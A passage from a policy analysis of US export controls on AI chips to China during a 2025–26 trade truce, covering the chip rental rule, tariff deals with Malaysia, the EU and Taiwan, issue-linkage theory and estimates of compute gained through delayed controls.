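The announcements came after Huang's return to Nvidia, which Trump had lobbied for. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told Bloomberg that China had probably planned the extension before then, but might have announced it early to send Trump a message. He thought Beijing saw Huang's return as proof that Trump still believed in selling technology to China. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University instead thought China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch", rather than rewarding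 Huang's return.

China had reacted far more sharply to the Affiliates Rule in October 2025, but that rule covered many more goods and companies. The rental rule mainly affects AI developers and could prove mild in practice. Beijing also had reasons to want calm, since Xi faces a leadership congress in 2027 and the presidents were due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Florida.

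So far Washington has tightened one control during the truce without losing the minerals deal. It may not be able to do so again without more serious consequences. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said Beijing was being patient while American agencies settled their differences, but that it could still act.

### Early effects on Chinese AI companies

Suppliers went further than the rule required. Nvidia's distributors reportedly told customers that they would not sell to companies that rented any amount of computing power to Chinese businesses. Data centre operators in Southeast Asia that had bought chips to meet Chinese demand now have to find other customers or apply for licences.

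Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, abandoned a $150 million deal to lease data centre capacity in Indonesia, according to The Information. Reuters reported that Zhipu had not released its GLM-5.5 model, due in November, and that the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. A model due that month should have been nearly finished when the rule took effect, so Zhipu may lack chips for the final stages of training or for serving users. Ordinary development problems could also have contributed to the delay.

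Operators that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies must obtain licences within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face unspecified "future export restrictions". The truce expires on 10 January, so the two governments will be discussing its renewal while BIS considers these applications. BIS could offer generous licences as a concession without publishing anything, much as Chinese officials can speed up rare-earth licences.

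ChinaTalk estimated that the rule would add about six months to the American lead in compute if the Commerce Department enforces it, but considered enforcement uncertain after Huang's return. IFP's forecasts imply a similar delay. Without rented chips, China would end 2027 with 6 million H100-equivalents instead of 8.8 million. With them, it would reach 6 million around May 2027, so losing them would set it back about seven months. This assumes that Chinese companies lose all their rented capacity and cannot replace any of it.

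The effect on AI models would probably be smaller. Greenblatt's formula for software progress suggests that if China lost a quarter to a third of its compute, it would make one to two months less progress a year. IFP put Chinese models only about six and a half months behind American ones despite a roughly 16-fold American advantage in training compute, partly because Chinese developers train on the outputs of stronger models, which the rule does not prevent.

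Some companies may turn to smugglers instead. Epoch AI attributed part of the rise in smuggling in 2025 to tighter controls, and the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips reached China while Washington was blocking the H20. The licences for the five countries should make smuggling harder, but only if BIS can tell a genuine buyer from a front company.

### Does the rule help Huawei?

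Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, thanked Trump in an interview with The Times and said overtaking the United States was only a "matter of time". David Shin of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses expects the controls to put pressure on China in the short term but speed up its push for self-sufficiency. Nvidia has little to lose for now, since American cloud companies can buy much of the supply that would have gone to Chinese customers.

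Huawei cannot replace the rented chips soon. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 1 million H100-equivalents equal about 260,000 B300-equivalents. Huawei would need one and a half to two and a half years to produce that much at 110,000–170,000 B300-equivalents a year, the range that best fits the evidence. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Feith told senators that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

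The argument is stronger for software. Renting let Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's CUDA platform even while Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's chips, because the rented chips were abroad. If developers lose that option, more of them will have to adapt their models to Huawei's chips. But Huawei was already pushing into training before BIS acted, having brought forward its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to early 2027.

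## Tariff deals that ask third countries to adopt chip controls

Malaysia became subject to American chip licensing in November 2026, a year after it promised to match American export controls in return for lower tariffs. The United States sought similar commitments from the European Union and Taiwan, offering tariff relief in exchange for policies that would limit China's access to chips. None of the three deals was legally in force by early December 2026, so it is hard to test whether such clauses work.

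### Malaysia's promise to match American controls

President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the agreement in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, four days before Trump met Xi in Busan. Malaysia signed for commercial reasons. Its trade ministry (MITI) warned in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) that without a deal Malaysian goods would face an American tariff of at least 24 percent instead of 19. Malaysia also risked a separate duty on its chip exports, which made up more than a quarter of its sales to the United States in 2024.

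Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) commits Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also make sure that its companies do not "backfill" the controls, which means taking orders that American companies have had to refuse. If BIS barred an American supplier from selling test equipment to a Chinese chip factory, for example, a Malaysian manufacturer could not fill the order, even if its product contained nothing American and lay outside BIS's authority.

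The rest of the agreement is looser. Malaysia would act "through its domestic regulatory process", with no deadline and no list of goods. It promised only to cooperate "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with organisations on the Entity List. In return, the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it administers its own export controls. No tribunal would settle disputes. If one government thought the other had broken the agreement, it could review the terms and act under its own law, which for Washington would probably mean a tariff. Either side could leave with 180 days' notice.

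Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, soon read the clause narrowly, telling the public that Article 5.2 "merely states" that the two countries will cooperate on sensitive technology, subject to Malaysian law, and that Malaysia already had a suitable law in its Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The ministry left out the promise to match all unilateral American controls. On its reading, Malaysia could claim to comply without changing any rules. Critics of coerced alignment expect this response, because a government that signs to avoid a tariff has little reason to do more than the text clearly requires.

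The US-Malaysia trade agreement never took effect because the two governments did not complete the exchange of notifications that would have started a 60-day countdown to its entry into force. It met a backlash in Malaysia, and the minister who negotiated it conceded before leaving office that it was lopsided, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. After the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, his successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the agreement was "no longer there", according to The Star's *ART is 'null and void', Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). But RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) reported that its legal status was unclear because neither side had sent a written notice of termination.

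By July Johari was promising to consult members of parliament before deciding on ratification (The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026)). Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* reported that when Washington proposed new duties in November, he told American officials, "You promised us a 19 percent tariff rate". That rate came from the agreement, which Malaysia had declared void and never ratified.

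### The European statement on AI chips

The EU's commitment is weaker in form. Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S., EU Announce Framework for Trade Agreement* notes that the joint statement of 21 August 2025 is non-binding. In it, the EU only "intends" to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It "plans" to work with Washington on technology security requirements in line with American ones, to avoid "technology leakage to destinations of concern", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025). The South China Morning Post pointed out that the statement never mentions China, though "destinations of concern" usually refers to it.

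The $40 billion purchase figure has no deadline and equals about five weeks of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its autumn 2026 rate. European companies would probably have bought that much anyway.

The United States promised to "endeavor to facilitate" chip exports once the security requirements were in place. Export Compliance Daily took this to suggest that Washington would withhold the chips until then. But sales of advanced chips to European buyers generally needed no licence, because BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. The United States was therefore offering Europe access it already had, and the offer would have been valuable only if Washington had threatened to remove that access.

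The European Commission also can do little alone, because national governments issue export licences in the EU. The Dutch government had restricted exports of ASML's best machines long before the tariff talks, and fifteen months after the joint statement it was lobbying against the MATCH Act. The statement did not settle how far European controls should follow American ones.

### Taiwan's investment and export-control agreements

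Taiwan matters far more than Malaysia to the control of advanced chips because TSMC makes them there. Under a January 2026 memorandum with Washington, Taiwanese companies agreed to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government offered at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. In return, Washington agreed to cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent and to let companies import a quota of chips duty-free while they built American factories, The Decoder reported in *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs*.

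The Standard's *US, Taiwan finalize deal to cut tariffs, boost purchases of US goods* reported that the $250 billion of investment included $100 billion that TSMC had committed earlier. By October 2026, TSMC had announced about $200 billion since Trump's return to office, and other chip and server companies had said they were willing to invest $55 billion, according to Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin. These figures are for planned investment, not money spent. The American factories would make the United States less dependent on Taiwan, but they would not change China's supply of AI chips much, because American rules already stop TSMC from making the most advanced ones for Chinese customers.

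The export-control commitments are in the second part, the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade of 12 February 2026. The two governments have no diplomatic relations, so their representative offices signed it. Article 5.2 of AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* is much more specific than the Malaysian text. Taiwan must:

- issue new rules to stop the diversion of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and computing hardware to "covered nations", which are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran;
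- align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule on semiconductors;
- set up administrative and criminal enforcement against export-control violations and smuggling;
- change its laws to allow "catch-all" controls for national security, and to control intangible technology.

A catch-all control lets officials stop unlisted goods if they suspect a dangerous use. Controls on intangible technology would cover transfers in which no goods cross a border, such as an engineer in Hsinchu emailing a manufacturing recipe to a factory in Shanghai.

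If Taiwan matched the foreign direct product rule, its government would become responsible for enforcing controls that until now have mainly been a matter between BIS and TSMC. Ching-Fu Lin, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, argued in *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal* that the old arrangement depended too heavily on one company's compliance with foreign law. The weakness is real, since Huawei obtained TSMC dies through shell companies while TSMC was subject to the American rule. Under the agreement, Taiwanese prosecutors could pursue such buyers and their local helpers.

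The agreement is not yet law, though Lin thought it would be largely insulated from ordinary politics. It needs approval from a parliament in which the opposition has a majority. In October, Premier Cho Jung-tai said he would submit the agreement and the memorandum only after Washington had finished its Section 301 investigation and confirmed Taiwan's benefits, according to UDN's *美車零關稅還要過兩關 卓揆談台美ART*. That decision is due in March 2027, so Taiwan's new legal duties cannot begin before then. If the agreement takes effect, either side can end it with six months' notice.

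Taiwan had also tightened its controls before signing. In June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of organisations that Taiwanese exporters may not supply without a permit. Such steps cannot be credited to the agreement, though it might make them last longer.

### Did Malaysia's practice change?

During the tariff talks, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin, effective 14 July 2025. The Sun's *Malaysia clarifies rare earth export terms with US under trade deal* mentions the stricter measures together with the negotiations over the agreement's security section. Washington was reportedly drafting limits on chip shipments to Malaysia at the time, so the threat of losing chips may have mattered as much as the tariff.

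The permit rule is based on a provision of the 2010 act that requires exporters to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know or suspect that goods will be misused. It works best on honest companies, because a smuggler who labels AI servers as ordinary computers will not apply for a permit. The rule's effect therefore depends on inspections at ports and airports.

There is little public evidence of enforcement. American prosecutors and journalists exposed the two cases that dominate Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers sent on to Malaysia, but that was before the permit rule. None of the best-known cases came from a Malaysian prosecution.

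Trade data are also inconclusive. Epoch AI found a gap between China's recorded server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia's recorded exports, but its figure covers both 2024 and 2025, and the permit rule was in effect for less than six of those 24 months. Comparing monthly figures from before and after July 2025 would be a better test, though a smaller gap could also mean that smugglers had moved to another route.

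Even perfect enforcement would not have stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysian data centres, which was the larger channel, because a permit controls only chips that leave Malaysia. American rules did not clearly restrict such rentals until November 2026, so Malaysia would still have allowed most of them if it had copied the American controls in force when it signed. The trade deal may also have encouraged the supply of chips for rent. In its statement on the agreement, the White House welcomed Malaysian purchases of American semiconductors, according to Newswav's *Malaysia signs agreement with US on critical minerals, trade expansion*.

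BIS's decision to require licenses for Malaysia shows that the country's promise to align with American chip controls did not reassure American officials. Of the five countries BIS named as diversion risks, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand had tariff arrangements with Washington, while Singapore and Brazil had none. By contrast, under changes made in July 2026, BIS presumes approval for most chip shipments to the United Arab Emirates, according to Legal 500.

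The listing is weaker evidence that Malaysia's permit rule failed, because BIS was responding to several years of diversion, most of which happened before the rule, and Malaysia's wider promise to match American controls had never taken effect.

The clauses could still add local enforcement, which American licensing cannot provide. BIS can refuse to let a server go to Malaysia, but once the server is in a warehouse there, only Malaysian officials can search the building or arrest its owner. Washington now has a more direct way to ask for that help, because BIS weighs the quality of local controls and cooperation when it reviews licences for the five countries. A Malaysian data centre operator that wants Nvidia's chips therefore has a stronger interest in good enforcement than it had under a tariff deal.

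### The tariff threat after the Supreme Court ruling

The February 2026 ruling weakened Washington's leverage over all three partners. Under the Malaysian agreement, if Malaysia makes a trade deal with another country that endangers essential American interests, the United States may end the agreement and restore the tariff rate in Trump's executive order of 2 April 2025. Taiwan faces a similar penalty if it signs a new bilateral trade agreement with China. The April 2025 rate no longer has a legal basis, so Washington cannot carry out either penalty as written.

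The ruling also removed the tariff benefit that Malaysia and Taiwan had made commitments to secure, because both now face lower rates than they negotiated. Malaysia currently pays only the 10 percent forced-labour duty, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%*, compared with the 19 percent it negotiated. Taiwan has a 10 percent rate that is not added to ordinary duties, UDN reported, compared with 15 percent in its agreement.

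The Section 301 duties proposed on 25 November would restore some of the pressure. The US Trade Representative set a higher alternative rate for partners with existing arrangements, which would apply if consultations and existing commitments prove unsatisfactory. The rates in the table come from Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026).

| Partner | Legal status of the deal | Tariff in the deal | Proposed rate | Rate if commitments are unsatisfactory |
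|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Signed, not ratified; declared void by its trade minister | 19% | up to 18% | up to 25% |
| European Union | Non-binding statement | 15% | 15% | up to 20% |
| Taiwan | Signed, awaiting submission to parliament | 15% | up to 15% | up to 25% |

An American official said the new duties would respect the limits in signed deals, according to Business Standard's *US proposes new tariffs on 14 trading partners, including India and China*. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, expects Taiwan to keep its 15 percent rate without reopening the agreement, Reuters' *台湾、米関税15％維持に自信 既存合意踏まえ* reported. Countries without a finished deal face higher duties. Vietnam's proposed rate is 35 percent, which would fall to 20 percent if it signed.

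Washington probably could not use these duties to enforce chip controls. Section 301 is meant to end the unfair practice that an investigation has found, and these investigations concerned industrial planning, cheap loans, market barriers and similar policies, according to The National Law Review. If Washington raised Malaysia's rate because its chip inspections were poor, an importer could argue in court that the penalty was unrelated to the finding. The threat also does not cover the industry that Malaysia most wanted to protect, since Johari said semiconductors were excluded from the assessment for now (The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*).

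Washington has stronger leverage over Taiwan. The January memorandum promises Taiwan preferential treatment in the Section 232 investigation of semiconductors, "taking into account Taiwan's economic and national security alignment", according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The Supreme Court's ruling did not affect Section 232, so Washington could lawfully threaten to withdraw that preference. Losing it would be costly for Taiwan because chips are its most important export.

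### Chinese retaliation against the partners

China warned in April 2025 that it would take countermeasures against countries that made deals with Washington at its expense. After Malaysia signed its agreement, China's commerce ministry told Malaysian officials that it had "grave concerns" about parts of the text. China had reason to worry, because Malaysia had promised in Article 5.1 to adopt measures of "equivalent restrictive effect" when Washington restricted imports from a third country for security reasons. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, maintained that this did not oblige the country to follow American sanctions and that Malaysia remained neutral.

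Beijing does not appear to have punished Malaysia for the agreement, which may be because it never took effect. The Nexperia dispute, in which China blocked the company's chip exports days after the Dutch government intervened, shows the kind of retaliation a partner could face. Malaysia depends on China for investment as well as trade. In November, Johari insisted on the 19 percent ceiling at an event for the Malaysian assembly plant of BYD, which is on the Pentagon's list.

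## What the cases share and where they differ

The United States asked Malaysia, the European Union and Taiwan to tighten chip controls, while its deals with China loosened or delayed its own controls. The table compares these cases, with compute in H100-equivalents.

| Case | What Washington offered | What it received | Compute that moved | How fast Washington could undo it | Who blocked or delayed it |
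|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2018 | An end to the seven-year ban | $1.4 billion, new managers, American monitoring; no stated Chinese concession | None of note | At once, after a new violation | The Senate tried to restore the ban and failed |
| Huawei, 2019 | Licences for some sales; no new tariffs | A promise of farm purchases | No known AI chips | Months; BIS tightened the rules in May 2020 | American officials, who issued no individual licences until November |
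| Design software, 2025 | Withdrawal of the May licensing letters | More magnet licences | None beyond the baseline | Days, by new letters | Nobody, after the London deal |
| H20, 2025 | Licences | Magnets, by some officials' account; an expected 15% of sales | About 450 (3,000 chips) | Days for new sales; never for delivered chips | Chinese regulators |
| Affiliates Rule, 2025 | A one-year suspension, later extended | Suspension of China's October mineral controls | No direct effect | Automatic return on 10 January 2027 | Nobody, though China licensed minerals slowly |
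| H200, 2026 | Licences for 879,868 chips | A 25% duty; no stated Chinese promise | About 80,000 by late October | Days for new sales; never for delivered chips | BIS during its review, then Beijing |
| Rental rule, 2026 | Months of delay, never formally offered | Calmer relations | 1–1.2 million already rented; the delay's share is unknown | BIS ended the delay on 16 November; operators have 90 days to get licences | The Commerce Department, according to Bessent |
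| Malaysia, EU and Taiwan, 2025–26 | Lower tariffs | Promises on export controls, none legally in force | No measurable change | Six months' notice for the two signed deals | Malaysia's government; Taiwan's government, which is waiting for Washington |

Most of the compute in the table reached Chinese companies through rentals, which no published agreement covered. Beijing did much of the blocking of H20 and H200 sales, although it was supposed to benefit from them. After the May 2026 summit, Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that looser chip controls were no longer a top priority for Beijing, because the controls push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers. Chinese officials also said that Washington had released the H20 unilaterally and not at China's request, according to Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*. If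 so, Beijing had little reason to send magnets in return.

### Why linking two issues can produce a deal

Tollison and Willett (1979) observed in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* that most well-known cases of issue linkage come from governments trying to extend their power in one area into others. They used the economics of exchange to show that linkage can also help governments conclude deals that benefit both sides. A deal that is worthwhile overall may fail because one side bears most of the burden. In Vaaßen's summary of their argument, linkage can remove this obstacle when governments do not compensate each other directly.

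The following example uses invented values. In one deal Washington licenses chips, and in the other Beijing ships magnets.

| | American government now | China | Later American governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | −2 | +5 | −5 |
| Magnets only | +6 | −3 | 0 |
| Both | +4 | +2 | −5 |

Washington refuses the chip deal on its own because it loses 2, and Beijing refuses the magnet deal on its own because it loses 3. Both sign the combined deal because Washington gains 4 and Beijing gains 2. The last column shows the security cost, which falls on later governments. In this example, it is 1 a year for the five years in which China uses the chips. With that cost included, the United States loses 1 overall, but the government that signs still gains 4. If Beijing then ships only half the magnets, the immediate American gain falls to 1 and the overall loss grows to 4.

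Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, modelled how a president can break a similar deadlock by getting a package past both Congress and a foreign government, although each would veto one half of it. Musgrave's main case is President Nixon, who got Japan to limit textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States then occupied. Nixon refused to make the same kind of link with Taiwan, so Musgrave concluded that a president's power to resist linkage may matter more than the power to force it.

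In Musgrave's model no player ends up worse off, because Congress can veto a bad package. Congress has had no such veto over chips because BIS can loosen or suspend a rule without congressional approval. The chip provisions in this year's defence package would restore part of that check.

### When linkage fails

*Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018), a survey of the economic literature, describes several ways governments can link issues. They can negotiate two issues together, as Washington and Beijing did before Busan. They can punish a breach on one issue with sanctions on another, as Washington did when it restricted design software because magnets had not arrived. Or they can threaten sanctions on one issue to make other countries join an agreement on another, as Washington did when it used tariffs to get Malaysia and Taiwan to adopt chip controls.

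Linking two issues, so that a breach on one is punished through the other, does not always make an agreement stronger. When the governments and the issues are alike, Conconi explains, linkage adds nothing, because a government that plans to cheat can cheat on both issues at once, which raises the reward for cheating along with the penalty. Linkage can help when the issues differ, as chips and minerals do, but here the difference favours Beijing, because its mineral licences are harder to check than a suspended American rule.

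Negotiations also become slower and more expensive as governments add issues and parties. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) reports that early work on linkage already stressed this. Outsiders can lose too, as European carmakers did when China restricted magnets during its dispute with Washington. Conconi mentions a view in political science that linked promises are often symbolic, and Malaysia's promise to match American controls fits that view so far.

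The best statistical evidence for linkage comes from alliance negotiations. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, studied talks about European military alliances between 1860 and 1945, including those that failed, and found that offers of trade cooperation substantially raised the chance of agreement. Prospective allies usually share security interests, so the result may not apply to rivals. Institutions may also help. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, used American farm-trade talks with Japan and the EU to argue that institutions make linkage more credible. The US–China truce had no standing body of its own until the Board of Trade met in November 2026.

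### Chokepoints on both sides

Linkage theory explains why governments exchange concessions, but not why some have such powerful ones to offer. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, pointed to the shape of global networks. Many networks, such as the SWIFT system for messages between banks, run through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can use it to gather information. It can also cut off an adversary, which they called the "chokepoint effect".

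Fishman argued in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint. Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the AI chip market, and China dominates rare-earth refining to a similar degree. In 2025 each government therefore controlled something the other could not quickly replace, and each could offer to release it.

Chips may be losing some of this power. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that they are no longer a permanent chokepoint, because smuggling is widespread and developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. It adds that countries increasingly compete on how widely they use AI. If this is right, Washington gives up less than it used to when it makes a chip concession, but Beijing should also be willing to offer less in return.

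### The case for bargaining with chip controls

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described using chip exports as leverage, which it called "bilateral horse-trading", as one of several options open to the Trump administration in May 2025, and recommended sorting countries into tiers instead. The administration has since acted as though a control gives leverage only if Washington is willing to lift it. The design-software letters are the best evidence for this, since Washington withdrew them in return for more magnet licences. The H200 case fits the argument poorly, because Washington gave up an established control without naming anything China would do in return.

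Just Security suggests that officials keep "foundational" controls, those central to long-term security, out of negotiations and trade only "transactional" ones, which they imposed to gain leverage. Officials could also safely drop controls on old goods that are widely available even inside China, such as some machine tools, but China would probably give little for goods it can already get.

A transactional control can do lasting harm even after Washington trades it away. When BIS restricted design software, Beijing moved funding to Chinese software companies, and its sense of urgency continued after BIS withdrew the letters, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. Washington gave China a lasting reason to replace American software in return for a temporary improvement in magnet supplies.

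Another argument for bargaining is that refusing to discuss chips also carries risk, because China can cause shortages. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, said that China's leverage over rare earths "ties the president's hands", according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. The factory closures of 2025 support her view. But in November 2026 Beijing extended its suspension of mineral export controls even though BIS had restricted chip rentals that month, so the president had more freedom than she suggested.

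Supporters also say that old chips lose value and that many already reach China anyway. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the H200 rule by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", Financial Express reported. This is a good reason to relax a control once China can make an equivalent chip in quantity, which it cannot yet do for the H200. RANE noted the argument that direct sales add no risk because third countries such as Malaysia already re-export restricted chips. That would be true only if legal chips replaced smuggled ones. With H200 servers selling in China for about three times their price a year earlier, buyers would probably have taken both.

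### The case against

CSIS makes the fullest case against bargaining, arguing that trading export controls has damaged their credibility. It also argues that Washington never treated them as bargaining chips before the current trade war, but President Trump did so with China in his first term, as the ZTE and Huawei cases show. *Export Controls*, a 2020 working paper, criticised him for it.

Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that such reversals lead China to expect Washington to back down, which weakens later threats (CFR). Events in 2025 fit her warning. China's April mineral controls helped bring concessions, and its wider October controls led Washington to suspend the Affiliates Rule. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes a broader pattern of "giving by Washington and tough responses from Beijing", and lists a halt in arms sales to Taiwan among the things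 Washington gave.

China had, however, used export restrictions to retaliate before the 2025 deals. It restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, and it banned gallium sales to the United States in December 2024, when the Biden administration was not offering to trade its controls away. Beijing probably learned from the 2025 deals that retaliation could win concessions. It restricted exports to Japan again in January 2026, and CSIS reports that rare-earth shipments there fell by 78 percent in the first two months.

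Critics writing for CSIS and Just Security also expect allies to hesitate before copying controls that Washington may later trade away. Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China* (2025) reports that a panelist at a Center for a New American Security event said European countries might drop plans to reduce their dependence on China. The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act is consistent with these predictions, but the money ASML would lose explains it just as well. Allies had also doubted the security reasons for President Biden's controls, according to Just Security. Taiwan is a counterexample, since it signed the most detailed export-control promises of any partner a month after BIS loosened the H200 rules.

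Companies may also lose trust and design American parts out of their products. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 54 percent said they had lost business because of licensing delays, but such delays can happen without any bargaining. The sudden H20 ban, which made Chinese buyers warier of American chips, is more direct evidence.

### What Washington can take back

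A suspended rule is the easiest concession to reverse. BIS could restore the Affiliates Rule without further notice, even before January, according to Crowell & Moring. But former American officials told Reuters that the year-long pause would let Chinese firms build workarounds, BusinessWorld reported. A listed company could sell part of a subsidiary and keep 49 percent, and the restored rule would not cover that subsidiary.

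Washington cannot recall delivered chips, and Beijing now controls whether most of the H200s that Washington licensed can be used. Chinese regulators have steered buyers towards Hong Kong, but the city lacks the data centres to run the chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* calculated that 500,000 H200s would need about 625 megawatts, more than the roughly 581 megawatts of all Hong Kong's data centres combined. The 600,000 chips reportedly stored there in November would need about 750 megawatts. Most of them will therefore stay idle until Beijing lets them into the mainland.

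Washington and its allies keep more control over exported chipmaking tools than over exported chips, because the tools need servicing, but each tool keeps producing chips in the meantime.

Rented chips are the easiest form of compute to withdraw, because an operator in Malaysia can close a customer's account the same day. But the customer keeps any model it has already trained. Washington could have offered rented compute during the truce and withdrawn it if mineral shipments stopped, but there is no public evidence that it asked for anything in return for letting the rentals continue.

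China's concession is easier to reverse, because a car factory uses up its magnets within weeks, while a data centre can run the same chips for years. If both governments stopped shipments on the same day, American factories would run short long before Chinese AI companies did. This favours Beijing in any exchange of chips for minerals.

### Counting the controls that Washington did not adopt

Licensed sales appear in company accounts, but shelved controls often leave no public record. Before the Phase One deal, the Commerce Department delayed wider restrictions on Huawei to protect the talks, RANE reported. The reported freeze of July 2025 followed the same pattern. At an event that summer, the researcher Winter-Levy said he was unsure when Washington would tighten controls on chipmaking tools, given the prospect of a trade deal (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The Affiliates Rule, which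 BIS suspended that November, had covered nearly 20,000 Chinese firms, according to Caixin Global (2025).

In February 2026 Reuters found that the administration had also shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations, limits on Chinese equipment in American data centres, and proposed bans on TP-Link routers and Chinese electric trucks. These measures concern security inside the United States and would have had little effect on China's compute. The truce was not the only cause of delay, since Kessler had slowed the measures through much of 2025 while seeking White House support, according to The Standard's version of the report. After the truce, officials told the staff who handle foreign technology threats to focus on Iran and Russia.

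One way to estimate what the talks held back is to compare BIS's Entity List additions during the truce with those in earlier years. CSIS counted an average of 50 Chinese companies added a year in 2019–2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. A sharp fall during the truce would suggest restraint, but the number might have fallen anyway, because BIS added many of the companies in 2023 and 2024 for helping Russia evade controls. The count also gives a small trading company the same weight as a large chip foundry.

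For a delayed rule, it is better to count the computing time that the delay allowed:

extra compute = compute the rule covers × years of delay × share the rule would have stopped

If the rental rule came three months late, covered 1 million rented H100-equivalents and would have stopped half of that use, the delay gave Chinese companies 125,000 H100-equivalent years (1 million × 0.25 × 0.5). The roughly 80,000 H200s delivered by late October would need about 19 months to provide as much. The three-month delay and the one-half reduction are assumptions, since no official has said when the rule was ready or how strictly BIS will enforce it.

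The missing dates are in government files, and Congress could ask BIS when agencies first circulated each draft rule on China and when they issued or dropped it. Agencies drop many drafts for ordinary reasons, so a fair test would compare the China drafts with drafts on other countries over the same period. It should also exclude controls that officials imposed mainly to trade away, such as the design-software letters.

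On present evidence, the talks have probably added more to China's compute through delayed controls than through licensed sales. That would change if Beijing let in the chips stored in Hong Kong. In one year, 600,000 H200s would provide 600,000 H100-equivalent years of compute, nearly five times as much as the three-month delay adds in the example.
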